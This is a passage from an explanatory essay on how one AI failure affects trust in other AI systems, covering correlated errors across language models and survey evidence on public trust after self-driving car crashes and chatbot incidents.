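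It is also unclear how long spillover lasts. Manoli and colleagues suggest repeating the questions weeks or months later to see whether participants' opinions of AIs recover. They excluded 16% of recruits from their first study and 21% from their second, mostly because they could not correctly say whether the assistant was an AI or a human, so the remaining participants were probably more attentive than the average newspaper reader.

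The experiments also did not test rare failures. In several of the benefits scenarios, a review found that most of the algorithm's calculations were wrong. This is much stronger evidence of a bad system than one dangerous answer in a million, and a reader might reasonably draw wider conclusions from it. An experiment on rare, severe failures would need to describe a system that is almost always right, report one severe error, and then measure trust in a second system.

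The benefits studies also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, a month after Longoni and colleagues published them online. "An algorithm" was then an abstract idea to many people. Many can now name several chatbots and have opinions about which is best, and this familiarity might make AI systems seem less alike. But Manoli and colleagues still found spillover to AIs in general in a paper published in 2025, so familiarity has probably not removed it.

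### When one failure is evidence about another system

Longoni and colleagues write in the subtitle of *Algorithmic Transference* that people "overgeneralize" AI failures. They argue that government agencies build their systems separately or buy them from various contractors, so the systems are unlikely to resemble one another. But most participants did not know this, and two states might well use the same contractor. Participants who read that the systems were different largely stopped generalising, which was reasonable. To prove that people overgeneralise, researchers would have to compare people's expectations with how often such systems share faults.

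In the earlier calculation, the parent who saw one dangerous dose became about 90% sure that the chatbot was a bad one, which gives a dangerous dose once in a thousand answers instead of once in a million. Suppose the parent had started with a 1% suspicion that the rival was equally bad. Let s be the probability that the two chatbots run on the same model and are therefore either both good or both bad. Then

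probability that the rival is bad = s × 90% + (1 − s) × 1%.

| Probability of a shared model (s) | Probability that the rival is bad | Chance of a dangerous dose per answer from the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 45.5% | 1 in 2,200 |
| 100% | 90% | 1 in 1,100 |

If there is even a 10% chance that a rival chatbot runs on the same model as the one that failed, the rival is about nine times as risky as it seemed before. A parent who doesn't know which model the rival uses is therefore right to become more wary of it, though not as wary as of the chatbot that failed.

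The right value of s depends on where the fault lies. If the model itself misplaces decimal points, other products built on it may make the same error unless their developers have added a check. If the first company's app made the mistake when converting millilitres to teaspoons, the rival's app probably does not share it.

### Correlated errors between models

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many firms rely on one underlying model and so make the same errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) points out that trying another provider then offers much less protection than people expect. If two chatbots each independently gave a wrong dose once in a million answers, both would get the same question wrong once in a trillion. If they ran on the same model and always failed together, both would be wrong once in a million, and checking one against the other would catch none of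 those errors.

Copies of one model usually fail together, though not always, because their answers involve chance. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model on 50 questions. The correction used earlier for similar test prompts gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

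Models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement on wrong answers was higher between models from the same company, models with the same basic design, and more accurate models. As models improve, they may therefore share a larger proportion of their remaining errors.

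Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two students who have never met will often choose the same wrong answer. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the same leaderboards, allowing for the difficulty of each question and answer option. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

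But this adjustment can hide real similarity. The researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a weakness, the questions it affects simply look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the models did not appear correlated. A correlation appeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the leaderboard data cannot show which explanation is right.

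The choice of measure can mislead too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Because the same outcome is subtracted from each model's forecast, the errors are correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happened, two forecasters who each picked random numbers between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The reported figures are therefore weak evidence that the three models make similar forecasts.

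How far the parent should generalise from a shared error depends on its cause. If the first chatbot failed because the question was hard, perhaps involving an unusual imported medicine, the parent should expect other chatbots to do badly on that question too but need not doubt their other answers. If it failed because of a fault in its model, the parent should be wary of any product built on that model, even on easy questions. None of these studies measured how often different models share rare and severe failures. Measuring that would take far more questions than a leaderboard contains.

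Some people may also find that every system they try fails them. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* describes a 2023 analysis, led by Rishi Bommasani, of deployed machine-learning systems for images, language and speech. The analysis found patterns of failure that could not be seen by examining each model alone. Someone whom one speech recogniser misunderstands might therefore be right to expect little from the next, even if most users would benefit from trying it.

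Longoni and colleagues recommend telling the public that AI systems differ, but this would reassure people whether or not it was true. A company could honestly describe its chatbot as a separate product and still run it on the model that had just failed elsewhere. Requiring companies to name the underlying model would help, but models with different names can still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that one Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no public statement linking the two. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that auditors should compare how models behave. After a severe failure, an independent tester could give rival products the question that caused it, along with many variants, and publish which products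 also failed.

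## Public trust after real incidents

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman wheeling a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. In the spillover experiments, people answered questions a few minutes after reading about a failure. Herzberg's death, by contrast, stayed in the news for weeks, and several pollsters had asked about self-driving cars shortly before it.

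A single death was weak statistical evidence about how safe automated vehicles are. Stanford CIS (2018) pointed out within days that about one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, and that automated vehicles had driven far less than that. If they had driven 10 million miles, one death would be consistent, at the 95% level, with a true death rate anywhere from a quarter of the rate for human drivers to 56 times that rate.

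The circumstances of the crash were more informative than the count. Official investigators blamed the car's human operator, who was looking at her phone, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, according to BTW Media. Anyone who learned this had good reason to trust Uber's test programme less. But the investigators published their conclusions long after the first polls. In the week of the crash, the local police chief said it was probably unavoidable, but experts who had watched the videos disagreed (Dawid, 2018, *Failure of Automated Driving Technology Blamed for First Pedestrian Fatality*).

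### A survey that was already running

*Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a natural experiment. Its online survey of American adults opened about two weeks before the crash and closed on 30 April, with 1,409 responses. It was designed to study how pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users saw automated vehicles. After the crash, people's trust, acceptance, perceived safety and general impression of the vehicles all fell significantly. All but perceived safety returned to their earlier levels about a month after the crash. Perceived safety had not recovered when the survey closed two weeks later.

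The timing of the crash was unrelated to the study and the questions stayed the same, so this is better evidence than most polls. But different people answered before and after. If technology enthusiasts rate their trust at 4 out of 5 and everyone else at 2.5, a drop in the enthusiasts' share of respondents from 60% to 40% lowers average trust from 3.4 to 3.1, even though nobody has changed their mind. Tapiro and colleagues accounted for age, gender, education, place of residence and main form of transport, but people of the same age and education can differ in how much they like new technology. The crash may also have affected who chose to answer. The recovery, too, could partly reflect a different set of people answering in late April.

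On 23 March, five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, crashed in California, killing the driver. The survey therefore measured the effect of both deaths and of what people read about them.

### Polls and tweets before and after a crash

*Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports two polls of drivers by the American Automobile Association (AAA). The share who said they would be too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in December 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Among millennials it rose from 49% to 64%. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, chance would very rarely produce a ten-point change. The Uber crash, which happened between the polls, is the most likely reason for the rise. But it is hard to be confident of that, because the share had fallen from 78% to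 63% during 2017 with no event as prominent to explain it.

The change on Twitter looks much larger. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* (Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues, 2021) analysed over 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the two crashes. The share of tweets about self-driving technology that were negative rose from 14% to 46%.

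A change in who was posting could account for all of this. If 14 of 100 tweets are negative and 59 more people then post negative tweets about the crash, the negative share rises to 46% without anyone changing their mind. Software that scores sentiment may also count a word like "killed" as negative in a neutral news report. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* cites research in which people who liked the technology stopped tweeting about its good points after an accident, which would also raise the negative share.

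Polls after an earlier death found much less change in attitudes. A Tesla driver using Autopilot died on 7 May 2016, but the news came out only on 30 June. The consultancy AlixPartners surveyed Americans between those dates and again in mid-July. Fortune reported that awareness of self-driving technology had risen by about ten points and interest in it had fallen by about three. With 1,500 people in each survey, a three-point change is within sampling error. Boston Consulting Group compared August 2015 with July 2016 and found no significant change overall. Americans and Germans were slightly less willing to try a fully self-driving car, while the share of Chinese respondents willing to try one rose from 75% to 81%.

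In 2021, the polling firm Morning Consult told its respondents about crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and the federal investigation into them. The share who trusted autonomous vehicles then rose by one point, within the margin of error, and the share who lacked trust stayed the same, according to the summary in Ohio State University's *Nearly Half the Public Thinks Autonomous Vehicles Are Less Safe*. Only in this design did the researchers control what people learned, but it probably understates the effect of real news. A sentence or two in a questionnaire is much less exposure than weeks of footage, and people who have just given an opinion may not want to contradict themselves a minute later.

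Pollsters can also ask people directly whether an event changed their minds. For *AV Survey Results 2019*, Bike Pittsburgh asked this in Pittsburgh, where Uber and other companies had been testing self-driving cars since 2016. Of 795 respondents, about 60% said Herzberg's death had not changed their opinion about sharing the road with the cars, 37% said it had made their opinion more negative and 3% more positive. Yet respondents on average felt slightly safer around self-driving cars than those in the group's 2017 survey had. Nearly half of the respondents belonged to Bike Pittsburgh, a cycling and walking group, so they are not typical of the public, and the two surveys reached different people. Still, the results show that average feelings of safety can rise between surveys even when more than a third of respondents report a more negative opinion.

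Ogungbire and Pulugurtha (2023), in *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*, analysed 726 complete responses from the 2019 survey. Of the respondents whose opinion of autonomous vehicles had worsened, 36% felt safe sharing the road with them, compared with 77% of those whose opinion had not changed. The survey asked people only once, so the first group may well have felt less safe even before the crash.

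### How long the fear lasted

AAA has asked the same question about once a year. *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?* gives the 2019 figure, Teslarati gives the figures for 2021 to 2024, and My Central Oregon's *AAA* gives the 2025 figure.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride in a self-driving car | Prominent event since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| December 2017 | 63% | |
| April 2018 | 73% | Uber and Tesla deaths, March 2018 |
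| 2019 | 71% | |
| 2021 | 54% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| 2024 | 66% | Cruise collision, October 2023 |
| 2025 | 61% | |

Fear was almost as high in 2019 as it had been a few weeks after Herzberg's death, although trust recovered within a month in the survey by Tapiro and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible, because fear of riding is closest to perceived safety, the one measure that had not recovered in their survey. People may have approved of the technology in general again while remaining nervous about getting into a self-driving car. By 2021 the share who were afraid was below its level before the crash.

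The 13-point rise between 2022 and 2023 is the largest in the table, and it came before the Cruise collision. AAA's Greg Brannon linked the rise to high-profile crashes in which drivers had relied too much on existing technology. He may be right, but the link is hard to check. After the collision, fear was two points lower. Quartz nevertheless wrote that high-profile crashes had "no doubt" shaped poor opinions of the cars, and it singled out Cruise. It also reported that 91% of drivers did not trust self-driving vehicles. That figure includes the 25% who were unsure, according to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, and was also 91% the year before.

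Whether trust has recovered depends on which survey answer is used. In 2025, 61% were afraid, slightly fewer than in December 2017. But only 13% said they would trust a self-driving car, compared with 20% in April 2018, just after the deaths. The share who were unsure had grown from 7% to 26%, possibly because AAA changed how it asked the question, so comparisons across the whole period are unreliable. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives the 2025 sample as 888 people, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. A change between two polls of that size must exceed about six points to be statistically significant, so the fall from 66% the year before to 61% could be chance.

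The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports less favorable results from a separate yearly survey of about 2,000 people, which kept its definitions constant. Trust in cars that drive themselves without supervision fell over the period, as did comfort with fully automated robotaxis. But trust rose in systems that steer and control speed while the driver stays in charge. Among 316 drivers who answered both early and late in the period, the share who would be most comfortable owning a self-driving car fell from about 34% to 25%. They were also about five years older by then, and older drivers tend to prefer less automation.

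The foundation's researchers suggest that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses or driving through police scenes may have shaped opinion. That is plausible, but trust in supervised systems rose despite fatal crashes involving one of them, Tesla's Autopilot. Familiarity may have mattered more than news, since most newer cars now have supervised systems.

Some reluctance to use driverless cars has little to do with crashes. UC San Diego's *Americans Don’t Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes an analysis of a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 4,631 adults. About 85% expected the cars to put drivers out of work, and more than 46% expected a wider income gap. A good safety record will not change the mind of someone who avoids robotaxis for these reasons.

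### Cruise and Waymo after October 2023

In the Cruise collision, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which ran her over and then dragged her. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Regulators said the company had not at first shown them the part of the video in which the car dragged her. Cruise disputed this. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and a month later its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business.

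Regulators took Cruise's cars off the road before customers had time to stop using them, and the company's owner then withdrew its funding. Abraham and colleagues contrast self-driving cars with deepfakes, whose makers are scattered and anonymous. A regulator can stop a robotaxi company with one decision, so a single severe failure can end such a business even if public opinion hardly changes.

Waymo, Cruise's main rival, kept operating and by spring 2026 was offering rides in 11 cities, according to Gizmodo. This growth doesn't prove that people trusted it, because it also depends on permits and on how many cars the company can build. YipitData (2026) provides some evidence about individual riders, using receipts from 268 people in Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area who had started using Waymo. Their average number of ride-hailing trips with all companies rose from 22.8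 in the first half of 2025 to 25.3 in the first half of 2026, while trips by Uber customers who never used Waymo fell from 12.9 to 11.4. However, the Waymo users were unusually heavy users of ride-hailing, and people who like robotaxis are the least likely to give them up after a bad news story.

In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, 5% said they had ridden in a driverless car and 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had used a driverless ride-hailing service in the period they were asked about (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026).

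Other national surveys report that a higher share of people have ridden in a driverless car. *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports about one in 14, and Gizmodo cites a Gallup figure of about one in ten. Some respondents may be counting rides in a Tesla with a driver at the wheel. According to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, 22% of Americans in AAA's 2023 survey expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision.

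In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. This gap may exist because people who were already comfortable were more likely to take a ride, so it doesn't show that riding makes people more comfortable. Overall, 7% of adults were that comfortable, including the 2% who had also taken a ride. The survey would have produced the same results if all of that 7% had been comfortable beforehand and about three in ten of them had then taken a ride.

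InsideEVs reports that 56% of women in areas with Waymo worried more about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 69% elsewhere. This doesn't show that Waymo's presence reduced the worry, because the company may have started in places that were already friendlier to it.

People's opinion of a company and their willingness to use its service can move in opposite directions. In 2026, Americans' impression of Waymo declined while the share who would consider using it rose, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*. Whether a poll finds damage can therefore depend on which question the pollster asks.

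### Chatbots and agents

There is far less evidence about chatbots. No one seems to have published a poll that asked the same question about trust in chatbots shortly before and after an incident with a known date. There seems to be no such poll even for the Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI in August 2025 or the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, which the government announced in September 2026.

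OpenAI's reported user counts kept rising after the lawsuit and passed a billion within a year. Rising totals like these would hide a fairly large loss of users. If the lawsuit had led 10 million people to stop using ChatGPT, 100 million new users over the following months would have more than replaced them. No one can tell how fast the total would have grown without the lawsuit, either.

Market surveys also don't show whether reports of harm drive users away. The Agile Brand Guide's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 33.7% of Americans who had used generative AI in the past month named ChatGPT as the tool they most liked to use. Google's Gemini had gained the most ground. Some of its new users may have left ChatGPT because of reports of harm, or because they found Gemini better or already installed on their phones. The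 sample also excluded anyone who had given up on AI altogether.

An ordinary poll would probably miss a modest drop in trust. By surveying 1,000 people before an incident and 1,000 after, a pollster has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about six points. To have the same chance of detecting a three-point drop, each poll would need about 4,400 people. When small polls find no change, a collapse of trust is unlikely, but a loss of two or three points remains quite possible. Among a billion users, that would be tens of millions of people.

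People can use chatbots heavily while reporting low trust in them because their trust can depend on the task. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, only six participants, about 3%, expressed unrestricted trust in chatbots, and a common theme was that trust depended on what was at stake. Similarly, J.D. Power found that 54% of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food, but only 31% did for transporting children. The parent in the dosing example could stop asking about medicines but keep asking for recipes, and OpenAI would still count them as an active user.

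Habit may also keep people using a chatbot after a failure. Someone who opens the same app 20 times a day does not reconsider the choice each time. Others lack an alternative they can afford, such as a doctor who answers at midnight, or have an employer who expects them to use the tool. Developers could use data they already hold to work out which explanation matters most. If people restrict their trust to certain tasks, they should ask fewer medical questions after a medical failure but continue to ask other questions. If habit keeps people using a chatbot, a failure should deter new users more than established ones. If people stay for lack of an alternative, those who also subscribe to a rival should leave first.

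Many users may also never have come across the failure in question. Some participants in the *Calibrated Trust* study had not known that chatbots invent facts, and apparently lost trust when they read the survey's example. One said that every answer they had ever received now made them feel insecure. In the 2021 Tesla poll, by contrast, reading about crashes changed almost nothing. Perhaps drivers already knew that cars crash, whereas this type of failure was new to these chatbot users.

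### Why some events have a larger effect

Stanford CIS noted that about 100 other people died on American roads the day Elaine Herzberg was killed. None of their deaths became international news. In 1988, Roger Kasperson and colleagues proposed a general explanation for such differences, which they called the social amplification of risk. Journalists, officials, campaigners and neighbours can each make a risk seem larger or smaller as they pass on news of an event. The reaction then leads to further effects, such as new regulation, lost sales or suspicion of similar products. These may do more damage than the original accident. The framework also covers risks that people hear too little about, such as road deaths.

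The novelty of a failure probably amplifies the loss of trust. Tapiro and colleagues call what they measured a "first failure effect", and AAA's figures, which rose after the deaths in 2018 but not after the Cruise collision, fit the idea. But the woman whom the Cruise car dragged survived, so the events also differed in severity. The 2016 crash suggests that novelty alone is not enough, because opinion hardly moved after it even though it was the first death widely linked to Autopilot. Researchers cannot repeat a first failure, but they could test the effect of novelty by describing the same accident to some people as the first of its kind and to others as the tenth.

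The effect on public trust may also depend on who the victim was. Herzberg was a bystander who had not agreed to take part in a test, while the man who died in 2016 had chosen to use Autopilot. She was also identifiable to the public. Psychologists have studied the effect of identifiable victims mainly through donations to charity, with mixed results. None of the surveys described here varied what people learned about the victim. Bike Pittsburgh's respondents often referred to Herzberg by name, but the survey question had named her.

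Several respondents wrote that the crash had not changed their view of self-driving cars but had badly damaged their view of Uber, which they accused of shifting the blame. Some believed that Uber had darkened the video to make Herzberg look harder to see, although the police had released it. A company can therefore lose trust over a cover-up that people merely suspect. Unlike participants in laboratory studies, these respondents did not generalise from one system to others, perhaps because Pittsburgh's cyclists had met several companies' cars and could tell them apart.

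Cruise's handling of its video and OpenAI's long delay in reporting the Medicare breach suggest that late disclosure makes matters worse, at least with regulators and ministers. No study described here has tested this with the public by presenting people with the same failure and varying only how soon the company admitted it. Such an experiment would be cheap, and its results would be useful to companies deciding whether to disclose a failure.

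Sustained news coverage is the hardest amplifier of distrust to isolate, because newspapers write more about events that already worry their readers. Coverage can also continue after the danger has gone. News-based counts of self-driving incidents, for example, rose slightly in the months after Cruise stopped driving. Trust recovered quickly in spring 2018, which might mean that the effect fades when coverage does, but Tapiro and colleagues did not track what their respondents had read. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha suggest that positive information could offset the damage to trust from a crash, but a company could not yet rely on this, because it is based on associations in a survey that gave nobody any information. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive regular good news, bad news or neither for several weeks, then ask how safe they feel and see whether they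 still take a ride in a self-driving car.
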